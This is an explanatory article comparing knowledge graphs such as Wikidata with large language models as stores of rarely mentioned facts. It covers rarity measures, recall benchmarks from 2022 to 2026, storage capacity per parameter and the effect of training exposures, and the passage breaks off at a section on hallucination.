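# Knowledge graphs and language models as stores of rare facts: recall, reliability and upkeep

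## What is a knowledge graph, what is a model's memory, and what makes a fact rare?

A knowledge graph is a database of facts about identified things such as people, places, books and species. Each fact is a triple, or statement, with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw). A large language model is a neural network that learns from a huge body of text to predict how a text continues. It stores facts as a by-product of this training, without anyone entering them one by one, so it will complete "Marie Curie was born in" with "Warsaw". Either store works for facts about Marie Curie, but they perform differently on the long tail, which is the majority of entities that each get little attention.

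Heist, Hertling and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graphs on the Web*, trace the name to Google, which coined it for marketing, and list four typical features of a knowledge graph: it mainly describes real-world entities and the relations between them, has a schema that sets out the possible classes and relations, allows in principle any entity to link to any other, and covers many topics. The schema makes precise queries possible, but it also excludes any fact that fits no existing relation until someone adds one. On the public graph Wikidata, adding a relation takes a discussion among editors. A language model has no such schema and can learn from anything that people write down.

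### One obscure fact, stored twice

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, who wrote the 1996 book *Choke*. The question was part of *Head-to-Tail*, their test of how many facts language models hold. The reference answer, taken from the book site Goodreads, was Stuart Woods. GPT-4 answered Chuck Palahniuk, whose far better-known *Choke* came out in 2001.

A graph can keep the two novels apart because each has its own identifier. Wikidata does this for the singer Elvis Presley (Q303) and his album *Elvis Presley* (Q610926). An editor or a program records the relation "author" and the identifier of Stuart Woods under the identifier of the Woods novel. The entry can also include a date and its provenance, a reference to where the statement came from. A query in SPARQL, the standard query language for graphs such as Wikidata, is essentially a triple with a gap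 in it, (this novel, author, ?), and the database returns whatever fills the gap. The weak point is the earlier step of entity linking, where a person or program has to match the word "Choke" in the question to the right identifier, and a careless match produces Palahniuk here as well.

A language model stores the same fact as a change to its weights, the network's billions of numerical settings. When the training text mentions Woods's novel, the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the words that actually follow and adjusts the weights slightly to make those words more likely. The model uses the same weights for every other fact and for grammar, so the fact has no row of its own, no date and no recorded source. The usual way to retrieve it is to have the model generate text. Given a question, the model computes probabilities for the next word or part of a word, outputs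 one, and repeats. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) notes that the expected change a fact makes to the weights is proportional to how often the fact appears in the training text. Most writing about a novel called *Choke* is presumably about Palahniuk's, which would explain GPT-4's answer.

A model's parametric memory is the set of facts it can produce from its weights alone. In closed-book answering, the model answers from this memory without search, documents or tools. In retrieval augmentation, software looks up text or triples when a question arrives and gives them to the model with the question.

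A wrong closed-book answer does not reveal whether the fact is absent from the weights or merely out of reach. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separate encoding from recall by looking only at behaviour, since outsiders cannot inspect the weights of most leading models. A fact is encoded if the model can complete it in a context like the one it trained on. To test this, they gave the model the text of a Wikipedia page up to the point where the answer appears, and had it either finish the sentence or answer a question placed there. Recall means producing a stored fact when asked. For that they dropped the surrounding text and asked four questions, two wordings in each direction (where did Oasis play their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club). They collected eight responses to each prompt $q$ and scored it as

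$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q},$$

where $c_q$ counts correct responses and $i_q$ incorrect ones. A fact counts as encoded if $g(q)$ exceeds 0.5 on at least one of the two context prompts. It counts as known only if $g(q)$ exceeds 0.5 on all four questions.

Calderon and colleagues chose that asymmetry deliberately, reasoning that any successful reproduction is evidence of storage, while real knowledge should survive rewording. But the definition itself creates some of the gap between encoding and knowing. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each prompt, it would encode 99% of facts and know about 66% of them. Refusals are also excluded from $g$, so one right answer and seven refusals give a perfect score, although less than 5% of responses were ones the grader could not mark right or wrong.

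### Wikidata, DBpedia and Google's Knowledge Graph

Wikidata, which the Wikimedia Foundation launched in 2012, can be edited by anyone and also takes in whole databases, such as the catalogues of national libraries. It held more than 123 million entries in October 2026, and about 1.65 billion statements in early 2025. DBpedia, which dates from 2007, consists of data that software extracts from Wikipedia, mainly from infoboxes, the fact tables beside the articles. OpenLink Software's *Announcing DBpedia Release 2025-06* lists 1.32 billion triples and 33.3 million entities.

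Google's Knowledge Graph, which supplies the fact panels in its search results, is private. *Public Knowledge Graphs* (2025), a University of Mannheim lecture, says of company graphs in general that "we usually know only little about them". In 2020, Google put its graph at over 500 billion facts about five billion entities. Search Engine Land (2025), citing outside tracking, reported that two updates in June 2025 cut the graph by 6.26%, or more than three billion entities. Those figures imply a total of nearly 50 billion entities before the cuts, about ten times Google's 2020 count. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from growth and how much from the tracking method.

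Even the public sizes of knowledge graphs are not directly comparable. Wikidata's query database stores labels, dates and sources as separate triples, so in 2025 it held about 16 billion triples, roughly ten for every statement an editor would recognise.

Wikidata is a curated graph, which means people check its statements or import them from databases. An extracted graph comes from software that reads text. One example from the Mannheim lecture is NELL, a research project that ran until 2018. Its software learned that the wording "X singer Y" signals band membership, so it turned "Nine Inch Nails singer Trent Reznor" into a triple. DBpedia falls between the two because its software uses mappings that volunteers maintain to read tables that people wrote.

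### When the query returns nothing

Public knowledge graphs work under the open-world assumption, which means that a missing triple shows only that the graph does not contain the fact. The fact may still be true or false. If the query for the author of *Choke* returns nothing, for example, the novel still has an author. A railway timetable works under the opposite, closed-world assumption. If it lists no 6:15 train, there isn't one, because the railway undertakes to list every train.

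A query can also return few or no results because the graph stores the fact in another form. The Mannheim lecture uses actors as an example. Wikidata has a class for actors, but its editors rarely use it and instead record acting as a person's profession, so a query for members of the class misses most of the actors in the graph.

One consequence is that nobody can read a graph's coverage, the share of the true facts in some domain that it contains, off the graph itself. The number of true facts has to come from somewhere else, usually an estimate. Heist and colleagues met this problem with the links that mark an entry in one graph and an entry in another as the same thing, because those links are incomplete too. They had matching software propose $F$ links. From the links already on record they worked out $P$, the share of proposals that are correct, and $R$, the share of true links that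 the software finds. The true number of links is then

$$C = F \times \frac{P}{R}.$$

If the software proposes 1,000 links, 80% of them are correct, and it finds half of all true links ($R = 0.5$), there should be 1,600 true links in total. This estimate assumes that the recorded links are a representative sample of all true links. If well-known entities are overrepresented in the sample and the software does better on them, $R$ will be too high and the estimate too low, and the uncounted links will be mostly in the long tail.

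A language model generates text in reply to any question and has no built-in equivalent of a knowledge graph's empty result. It may or may not reply "I don't know". Giving that reply instead of guessing is called abstention.

### Three measures of rarity

Badhe and colleagues point out that long-tail knowledge has no single agreed definition. Researchers mostly rely on counts, usually of views of the entity's Wikipedia page, statements about the entity in a graph, or training documents that mention it. Page views are one measure of what Sun and colleagues call traffic, which also includes votes on the film site IMDb, ratings on Goodreads and citations of academic papers. The number of statements is a measure of what they call density.

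Traffic and density often go together, since people record more about whoever interests them, but they can differ widely. About a third of Wikidata's items are records of scholarly articles, according to *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges* (Bluerasberry, 2026), a contributor's account of how that material strained the system. Wikidata's most used relation is "cites work", with over 313 million uses. A paper with eighty references can therefore have eighty statements and almost no readers, and it will rank higher by density than a village or a minor novelist that people do look up. Bulk imports generally have this effect, because they make the number of statements about an item depend on whether somebody had a database available to import.

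Traffic can also mislead as a measure of popularity. For people in the film business, Sun and colleagues added up the votes for the titles each person is known for. One of their questions is about Tj Singh, who did visual effects on *John Carter*. This rule credits him with every vote for the film, but a model's training text probably has a great deal about *John Carter* and very little about Singh.

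The number of relevant training documents is the measure closest to what the model had to learn from. It is also the hardest to get, because the companies behind the leading models do not publish their training text. Calderon and colleagues, who tested models from Google and OpenAI, recorded visits to Wikipedia pages instead. Counting documents also requires entity linking, because a search for "Choke" would otherwise count reviews of Palahniuk's novel as documents about Woods's novel of the same name.

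The measure of rarity should depend on the question. Document counts suit the study of why a model fails, and page views are better for predicting what people will ask. Statement counts are awkward for judging a graph's coverage, because an entity with few statements is then both rare and badly covered by definition.

### Head, torso and tail

Whichever measure of popularity researchers use, they need a line between popular and obscure entities. Sun and colleagues sort the entities from most to least popular and add up their scores from the top. The entities that make up the first third of the total score are the head, those that make up the next third are the torso, and the rest are the tail. The example below applies this rule to ten invented films with 900,000 votes in total, so each group gets 300,000.

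| Film | Votes (thousands) | Running total | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marrowby Junction | 300 | 300 | Head |
| The Ostler's Ghost | 160 | 460 | Torso |
| Tin Bishop | 140 | 600 | Torso |
| Nine Wet Sundays | 90 | 690 | Tail |
| The Quillan Affair | 70 | 760 | Tail |
| Low Tide at Penhallick | 50 | 810 | Tail |
| Mrs Addleby's Map | 40 | 850 | Tail |
| Kestrel County | 25 | 875 | Tail |
| Ferrous Street | 15 | 890 | Tail |
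| Grout | 10 | 900 | Tail |

One film is head, two are torso and seven are tail. (I have chosen tidy totals; on a short list a single film with 40% of the votes would leave the head empty, but with millions of entries the problem all but disappears.)

The split is far more lopsided on real data. Of the roughly 7.5 million titles on IMDb, which include shorts and television series as well as films, 767 are head, 4,113 are torso and the other 99.94% are tail. The tail therefore begins at about the 4,900th most-voted title, and its upper end must include many films that a keen filmgoer has seen. But most of the tail is very obscure, so a random draw from it will nearly always be an obscure title. Ranking by density gives a less lopsided split. When Sun and colleagues ranked DBpedia's entities by number of triples, 1.3% were head, 15.8% were torso and 82.9% were tail. A "tail" entity in one benchmark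 may therefore be much less obscure than a "tail" entity in another.

By definition, the tail also gets a third of the votes. If questions were distributed like votes, a third of them would be about tail titles. This is hard to check because the big search engines and chatbot companies do not publish their query logs.

### Scoring the answers

Leaving aside lucky guesses, a store's accuracy, the share of all questions it answers correctly, is its coverage multiplied by its recall. A store that contains 80% of the facts in a domain and returns 75% of what it contains will answer 60% of questions correctly. Low accuracy alone does not show whether the cause is coverage or recall.

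It also doesn't show what happened to the remaining questions. Sun and colleagues told each model to say "unsure" if it did not know, and sorted each response as correct, wrong or missing. That instruction partly determines how often a model abstains. In a check of 150 questions, removing it raised the share of wrong answers from ChatGPT, OpenAI's weaker model at the time, by 13 percentage points.

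The wrong-answer share is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including abstentions. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. A model that gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 40 has a wrong-answer share of 20% and a hallucination rate of 20 out of 60, or 33%. A model that gets 85 right and 15 wrong has a lower wrong-answer share, 15%, but a hallucination rate of 100%, because it guessed every time it lacked the answer. Sun and colleagues report the wrong-answer share under the name "hallucination rate", so their figures are not comparable with hallucination rates as defined here.

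## How well do language models recall facts about obscure entities?

In every test below that compares the two, language models do worse on obscure entities than on popular ones. The size of the gap and its main cause have changed since 2022. That year, GPT-3 correctly answered about one in five of the most obscure questions researchers asked it. By early 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro encoded nearly all the rare facts in a test drawn from Wikipedia, but when it answered without thinking first, recall failed for more than a third of them. There is much less evidence about entities without a Wikipedia article.

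### Early tests, 2022 to 2024

The models in these tests are obsolete, so their scores don't reflect how well current models recall facts. The experiments still matter because they linked recall to the number of training documents, and because one of them covered obscure films, books and scholars that later tests leave out.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to each test question. They could do this because the developers of their main models, GPT-Neo and BLOOM, had published the training text. A document counted as relevant if it mentioned both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. Entity-linking software took about three weeks to process the 2.1 terabytes of text. The counts are rough, because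 many of the documents counted as relevant did not contain enough to answer the question. When the team read one for each of 300 questions, only 33% did, though another 27% contained something useful.

The largest version of BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of trivia questions that had about ten relevant documents in its training data and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000.

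Questions about rare facts might be harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues checked this by comparing human annotators' answers with one another, and found that people were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But the annotators had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so the result shows only that these questions were no harder to answer from a page, and they could still be harder to answer from memory.

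As a stronger check, the team trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a public collection of web text, then trained a second model after deleting every document relevant to a set of trivia questions. The set had 100 questions from each band of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on). The second model did much worse on questions that had once had many relevant documents, while both models did badly on questions with few. The deletions removed about 30% of the text, so the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. A third model, trained without a random 30% of the text, would have shown how much of the drop came from that. The missing documents are the more likely cause, because the drop was much larger on the affected questions than overall.

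Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to answer rare questions well. Among the BLOOM models, accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of parameters, $N$:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} N.$$

Each tenfold increase in size thus added the same number of percentage points, $b$. If the trend held, a model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match the accuracy of people, or of a strong system built for the task. That is over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM model has. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure, $10^{15}$. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the data. The BLOOM models span about two and a half powers of ten in size, and the higher estimate extends the line by nearly seven more. The extrapolation also assumes that developers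 change nothing except size.

Collecting more web text did not look like a promising way to improve recall of rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues compared five training collections and found that a question with few relevant documents in one usually had few in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Adding a second collection of the same kind would therefore mostly add documents about facts the first already covered well.

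Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, sorted questions by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Their test set, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions, made by sampling Wikidata triples from 16 relations and putting them into fixed templates. Ten models answered the questions closed-book, meaning without any retrieved text. GPT-3, the best of them, got 35% right overall. On the 4,000 least popular questions, versions of GPT-Neo with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters got 15% and 16%, and GPT-3 got 19%. Larger models did clearly better only on popular entities, roughly those with more than 10,000 page views a month.

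Even those low scores probably include some lucky guesses. A model can often guess a country from a person's name, or answer "red" when asked for a colour. Accuracy was often high for relations such as country and sport, and depended little on popularity. It was lower for relations that are harder to guess, such as author and director, and in the larger models it depended much more on popularity.

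The two studies seem to disagree about how much larger models help with rare questions, since Kandpal and colleagues found steady gains and Mallen and colleagues found almost none. The most likely explanation is that they meant different things by "rare". Kandpal and colleagues took their questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and Mallen and colleagues point out that datasets like these are mostly about well-known entities. A rare question there can pair a famous subject with a seldom-mentioned answer, while PopQA's least popular questions are about subjects that hardly anyone looks up.

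Head-to-Tail, the 2023 test by Sun and colleagues that includes the question about *Choke*, covers more obscure entities. Its 18,171 questions come from IMDb, Goodreads, two academic databases and DBpedia, and each question template has equal numbers of questions on popular (head), less popular (torso) and obscure (tail) entities. GPT-4 did best of the 16 models, answering 30.9% of all questions correctly.

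| Questions about | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films and film people (IMDb) | 59.3% | 55.0% | 10.9% |
| Books (Goodreads) | 22.8% | 24.3% | 16.9% |
| Academia | 15.8% | 10.5% | 3.9% |
| General (DBpedia) | 47.6% | 36.5% | 27.3% |
| All | 40.3% | 33.4% | 19.0% |

The steep fall for films comes between torso and tail, partly because IMDb's tail is very large and mostly obscure. In the academic row, GPT-4 answered only 15.8% of the questions about head entities, possibly because even the entities at the head of a scholarly database are obscure in general web text.

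GPT-4 scored low partly because it declined to answer about 65% of tail questions. It answered 15.9% incorrectly. Small changes to the prompt shifted the balance between declining and answering incorrectly. When Sun and colleagues showed ChatGPT a solved example of the same type of question, its accuracy on the tail rose from 9.5% to 15.4%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 10.5% to 20.2%.

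GPT-4 scored much higher, 65.9%, in *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (Yuan, Pan and colleagues, 2024), probably mostly because the questions were different. Yuan and colleagues used a Wikidata triple only if the answer also appeared in the subject's Wikipedia article, chose relations likely to have a single answer, and replaced faulty questions by hand. They also put ten solved examples in the prompt. Half the questions were about the most popular quarter of facts, measured by page views, and half were about the least popular quarter. Every model they compared on popularity did much worse on the less popular facts.

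The effect of model size also differed between the two tests. LLaMA with 65 billion parameters beat the 33-billion version by 52.5% to 48.9% in the test by Yuan and colleagues, but scored slightly lower on Head-to-Tail, 17.8% to 18.2%. A larger model can store more facts only if its training text contains them. Yuan and colleagues had made sure that Wikipedia contained the facts they tested, whereas many of the Head-to-Tail answers may have appeared in a film or book database and hardly anywhere else.

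### WikiProfile: stored facts that models fail to produce

None of these tests separated encoding from recall. Calderon and colleagues did so with WikiProfile, a test set they published in February 2026. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages and write questions about them. They dropped a fact if a Google search turned up more than one answer to any of its questions. After a manual check, 2,150 facts remained.

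Each fact has two encoding prompts, four recall questions and multiple-choice versions of those questions. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI, with and without thinking (generating intermediate text before the answer). They always tested encoding without thinking, so that a model could not work out the fact from other information it had stored. The table gives results for six of the models as percentages of all facts. A fact counts as known if the model passes all four closed-book questions.

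| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encode 95% to 98% of the facts. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but encodes and recalls fewer of them, so a newer version is not always a better store of facts.

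Calderon and colleagues then compared facts from the least-visited fifth of the pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without thinking, it recalls 63.3% of the rare facts it encodes and 84.6% of the popular ones. It therefore encodes and recalls about 60% of all rare facts and 84% of all popular facts, a gap of 24 points. If it encoded rare facts as often as popular ones but recalled them no better, the share for rare facts would rise only to 63%. Encoding therefore explains about 3 points of the gap, and recall explains the rest.

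Counting a fact as known only if the model passes all four questions makes the recall gap look larger than it would on a single question. If success on each question were independent, pass rates of about 96% per question for popular facts and 89% for rare ones would produce the overall rates of 84.6% and 63.3%. In practice, a model that passes one question is more likely to pass the others, so the gap on a single question is probably between 7 and 21 points, which is still larger than the 5-point gap in encoding.

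Thinking before answering recovers much of what models miss when they answer directly. In models trained to think, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not known, and at most 20% of those that were not encoded. It helped most with rare facts, with Gemini 3 Pro's recall rising by 20.1 points on these, to about 83%, and by 11.3 points on popular ones, to about 96%. These figures are slightly too high because they count the facts a model gains by thinking but do not subtract the few it loses. The benefit also seems to depend on training. When Calderon and colleagues prompted the Gemma 3 models, which lack that training, to reason step by step, the larger ones gave the right answer less consistently.

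Recall also depends on the direction of the question. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text and 74% when it reversed that order, for example by giving the venue and asking for the band. Thinking reduced the difference from 9 points to 2. Reversed questions were no harder in multiple choice, so models could often recognise an answer they failed to produce.

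The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 encodes more facts than the 1-billion one and directly recalls a larger share of the facts it encodes, about 47% compared with 6%. Calderon and colleagues still conclude that scaling does not necessarily improve recall, because the share of all facts that the model encodes but cannot recall is also larger in the 27-billion version. But the smaller version encodes fewer facts, so it has fewer encoded facts that it could fail to recall.

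The encoded share is best read as a minimum, because a model may store a fact and still fail both encoding prompts. Later training can cause such failures. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, gave two versions of Gemma 3 27B the same kind of unfinished sentences about the areas of lakes and other places. The base version, trained only to continue text, completed 88% correctly, while the version trained further to follow instructions completed 58% correctly.

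WikiProfile's main limitation is that all its facts come from Wikipedia, which developers probably favour when they choose training text. Calderon and colleagues also looked for facts that models were likely to encode, so that they could study recall in small models too. A "rare" fact in WikiProfile is one from a little-read article, so the near-complete encoding is weak evidence of how well models encode facts about entities that have no article at all.

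### ElephantBench: rare facts with two accounts

Websites sometimes give different answers to the same question. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) presents ElephantBench, a set of 1,094 closed-book questions that require models to give both answers. One asks for Mother Teresa's reported date of birth, which one website gives as 26 August 1910 and another as 27 August.

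Pan and colleagues looked for such cases in web pages that score poorly on a filter like those developers use to select training text. They used software to find pages that contradicted each other about a fact, and a language model to turn the contradictions into questions. They kept a question only if each account had independent support from an authoritative public source and the question passed a final check by human reviewers. About one in eight of the 8,254 candidate questions passed.

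Complete recall means giving both accounts and no wrong answer. Partial recall means giving only one account, and anything else is a failure. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, did best of the 32 models, with complete recall on 52.4% of questions, partial recall on 45.3% and failure on 2.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had complete recall on about 50% of questions and also failed on fewer than 3%.

Those low failure rates do not show that leading models have mastered long-tail facts. Some of the subjects are famous, such as Mother Teresa, and a model avoids failure by giving either of two acceptable answers. Requiring independent support also excludes facts that appear in only one place. ElephantBench is more informative about how well models recall the less common account, which can be rare even when the subject is well known.

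The number of supporting documents mattered for the less common account, much as Kandpal and colleagues had found for whole questions. Pan and colleagues counted the pages in a public collection that supported each account. When support for the less common account was one standard deviation higher, complete recall was 15 points higher. The same increase in support for the more common account went with a 10-point drop in failures. This suggests that documents repeating the more common account helped models give some answer, but that models needed documents with the less common account to answer completely. These are only correlations, and the page counts don't come from the text that each model trained on.

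Model size had a similar effect. Failures fell from 81.4% of questions for the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 to 8.5% for the 397-billion-parameter version. Complete recall rose from 1.7% to 32.3%, but partial recall, in which the model could give one account but not both, rose by more percentage points, from 17.0% to 59.2%.

A model that gives only one account may still have the other stored in its weights. When Pan and colleagues enabled reasoning in GPT-5.6 Sol, complete recall rose by 14 points, so the model must have stored many second accounts that it did not otherwise produce. But in some cases a model gave both dates or figures without reasoning, then with reasoning treated one as the consensus and left out the other.

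### ShadowBench: newer models on popular and obscure entities

*ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) compared newer models on popular and obscure entities in November 2026. It ranked Wikipedia subjects in three fields by a score combining page views, number of references and article length, and took the top and bottom tenths. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions that name the entity.

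| Field | GPT-5.4, top tenth | GPT-5.4, bottom tenth | Claude Sonnet 4.6, top tenth | Claude Sonnet 4.6, bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 97.6% | 89.1% | 98.8% | 91.6% |
| Tennis | 93.4% | 85.1% | 93.4% | 84.8% |
| Actors | 96.8% | 77.6% | 99.1% | 78.4% |

Both models do worse on obscure entities in all three fields, by 7 to 21 percentage points. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters fell further on actors, from 64.8% for stars to 33.6% for minor actors. Large recent models have evidently learned far more about minor actors, but they are still less accurate on them than on stars, where they reach 97% or more.

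These scores are not comparable with closed-book scores because multiple choice rewards guessing and lets a model recognise an answer it could not have produced, as WikiProfile's reversed questions showed. The "obscure" entities are also fairly well documented, since each had to have an infobox and an article of at least 15 sentences. The popular group is small, and all 1,164 questions about popular actors concern the same 20 people.

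Maharjan and Liu then replaced the name with a description, so the model had to work out who the question was about. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell only slightly for popular actors, from 96.8% to 95.4%, but for obscure actors it fell from 77.6% to 56.9%. Users asking about a minor actor are therefore much more likely to get a wrong answer if they describe the actor because they can't remember the name.

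Pan and colleagues also compared questions that name their subject with questions that describe it, and found no significant difference across eight leading models. The results are compatible if descriptions mainly make questions harder when the subject is obscure. The ElephantBench version of the Mother Teresa question describes her as an Albanian-born nun who founded the Missionaries of Charity and won the 1979 Nobel Peace Prize. Those details leave little doubt about who she is, whereas a single fact about a minor actor's career is a much weaker clue.

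### Beyond Wikipedia

Of the tests above, only the one by Sun and colleagues drew large numbers of questions directly from film, book and academic databases, where many entries have no encyclopaedia article. Its best score on tail films, 10.9%, came from a 2023 model. Current models would very probably do better, but the tests from 2026 don't show how much better.

We can't safely assume that current models also encode nearly all of these facts. Even a little-read Wikipedia article belongs to a source that developers value and other websites copy. But the name of a visual-effects artist on a forgotten film may appear in only one database, which a developer never included in the training text. Thinking longer can't help a model answer a question about such a fact unless it can infer the answer from something else.

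The survey by Badhe and colleagues extends the long tail beyond obscure people and works to languages, cultures, specialist fields and historical periods that have left little text online. In one test it describes, models ranked American holidays accurately but did much worse on cultural events in regions such as Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. In law, models that do well on standard bar-exam questions often invent answers about local statutes and lower-court procedures. Tests like Maharjan and Liu's, which use only English questions about Wikipedia subjects, cannot detect most of these gaps.

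## Why do models lose or fail to reach rare facts?

A language model may fail on a rare fact because its weights had no room for it, because the training text mentioned it too few times, or because the model stored it but cannot produce it when asked. Lack of room matters mainly for small models. Large models have room to spare, so the facts missing from their weights are probably mostly those that the training text rarely or never mentioned. Many other rare facts are in the weights but hard to retrieve.

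### Room in the weights

Researchers measure a model's storage capacity in bits. Picking one item from a list of $N$ equally likely items takes $\log_2 N$ bits, so naming one university out of 300 takes about 8. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured the capacity of small models they trained only on biographies of invented people, each with a randomly chosen gender, birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer. A birth date, with 12 months, 28 days and 200 years to choose from, takes about 16 bits, and a whole biography takes 47.6 bits plus the name. Because the details were random, a model had to store them and could not work them out from anything else.

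The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated from each model's predictions how many bits it must have stored per parameter. When each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, the fullest models held about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. The shape of the network made little difference, and neither did rounding the weights to 8 bits each after training, but rounding them to 4 bits cut storage to 0.7 bits per parameter. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each word. An ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter as a version with 32 experts.

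Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on strings of random tokens (words or pieces of words) and measured how much more compactly each model could encode the strings it had trained on. All the information in the strings counted toward the total, and the models didn't have to answer questions about it. The biography models also had to learn English sentences, which didn't count toward their total, and Allen-Zhu and Li checked that the models could use the stored details to answer questions. So 3.6 is closer to a limit on raw storage, and 2 is the better guide to usable facts.

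Both figures can vary between experiments. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (May 2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues with random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter, well below the 2 to 4 bits that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes from earlier work.

At 2 bits per parameter, a rough calculation shows how large a model would need to be to hold Wikidata. Given a subject and a relation, the model has to name the object. If the object could be any of Wikidata's 123 million entries, that takes $\log_2 123{,}000{,}000 \approx 27$ bits. For the 1.65 billion statements that Wikidata held in early 2025, the total is

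$$1.65 \times 10^9 \times 27 \approx 45 \times 10^9 \text{ bits},$$

or about 22 billion parameters. This is only an illustration. It leaves out the spelling of the names, which would add to the total, and it charges 27 bits for every object, although a country takes about 8 and a long catalogue number can take more than 27.

But BLOOM's 176 billion parameters gave it about eight times that much room, so lack of room alone cannot explain why it correctly answered only a quarter of the trivia questions that each had about ten relevant training documents.

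Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, estimate that a model would need far more parameters to store Wikidata, 1,000 billion. Much of the difference arises because they counted labels, dates and sources, which brought the total to about 15 billion triples, roughly nine for every statement. Even a simplified export has 8.08 billion triples, according to OpenLink Software's *Announcing Wikidata Truthy Release 2025-11* (2025). The remaining factor of about five arises because their models stored less per parameter, partly because they were trained on each fact 100 times instead of 1,000. At that storage rate, the 1.65 billion statements would need about 110 billion parameters, still fewer than BLOOM has. Their estimate is also a long extrapolation, since their largest model had half a billion parameters.

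A small model such as Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, however, could hold only about 2 billion bits. That is less than a twentieth of the Wikidata total, and some of that capacity goes to grammar, computer code and everything else in its training text. Lack of room is a plausible reason why the model encoded only 14% of the facts in WikiProfile, while the 27-billion-parameter version encoded 76%.

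### Too few exposures

When Allen-Zhu and Li cut the number of exposures from 1,000 to 100, storage fell to about 1 bit per parameter. At that rate, the Wikidata statements would need 45 billion parameters instead of 22 billion, which is still modest. But 100 mentions is a lot for a rare fact, and these models were trained only on the biographies they were supposed to learn.

Adding junk to the useful biographies made the results much worse. Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of the training text with biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared and few of whom appeared twice. The useful facts still had 100 exposures each, but the models stored only about a twentieth as much about them as they had without the junk. Repeating the useful facts more often made up for most of the loss. With 300 exposures amid the junk, the models stored a third as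 much as they had with 100 exposures and no junk, and with 1,000 exposures they stored about three-quarters as much.

Junk data that repeatedly described the same 1,000 people did no harm. The damage seems to come from a constant stream of new facts, each of which changes the weights slightly and interferes with what the model has already stored. Web text contains many of these facts, such as product serial numbers.

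Putting a special marker in front of every useful biography reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to putting "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia article. If models learn to recognise good sources in a similar way, a fact from a little-read Wikipedia article will have an advantage over an equally rare fact from an obscure website.

Lu and colleagues found a similar need for repetition with real facts, which they took from a table of 10 million companies. With fewer than about 35 passes through the facts, their models could reproduce almost none of them accurately. Capacity then rose quickly and levelled off at around 1,000 passes, following the curve

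$$C(E) = C^* - \alpha e^{-\beta E},$$

where $E$ is the number of passes, $C^*$ is the most facts the model can ever hold, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. Developers usually make only about one pass through their training text, so a fact that appears in a single document gets a single exposure. The order of training mattered as well. When a model learned one set of facts and then another, the second set overwrote much of the first, and a rare fact has few later mentions to reinforce it.

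Leading models probably need fewer exposures than this. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites evidence that models with 7 billion parameters learn facts more effectively than models with 1 billion, and the models in both of these studies were smaller still. Gemini 3 Pro also encodes 94.5% of WikiProfile's rare facts, which would be hard to explain if each fact needed hundreds of mentions. The number it does need is unknown because outsiders cannot count the mentions in its training text.

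### Facts seen once, and facts never seen

Even a model that stored everything it read would give some wrong answers. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no pattern in the training text can predict.

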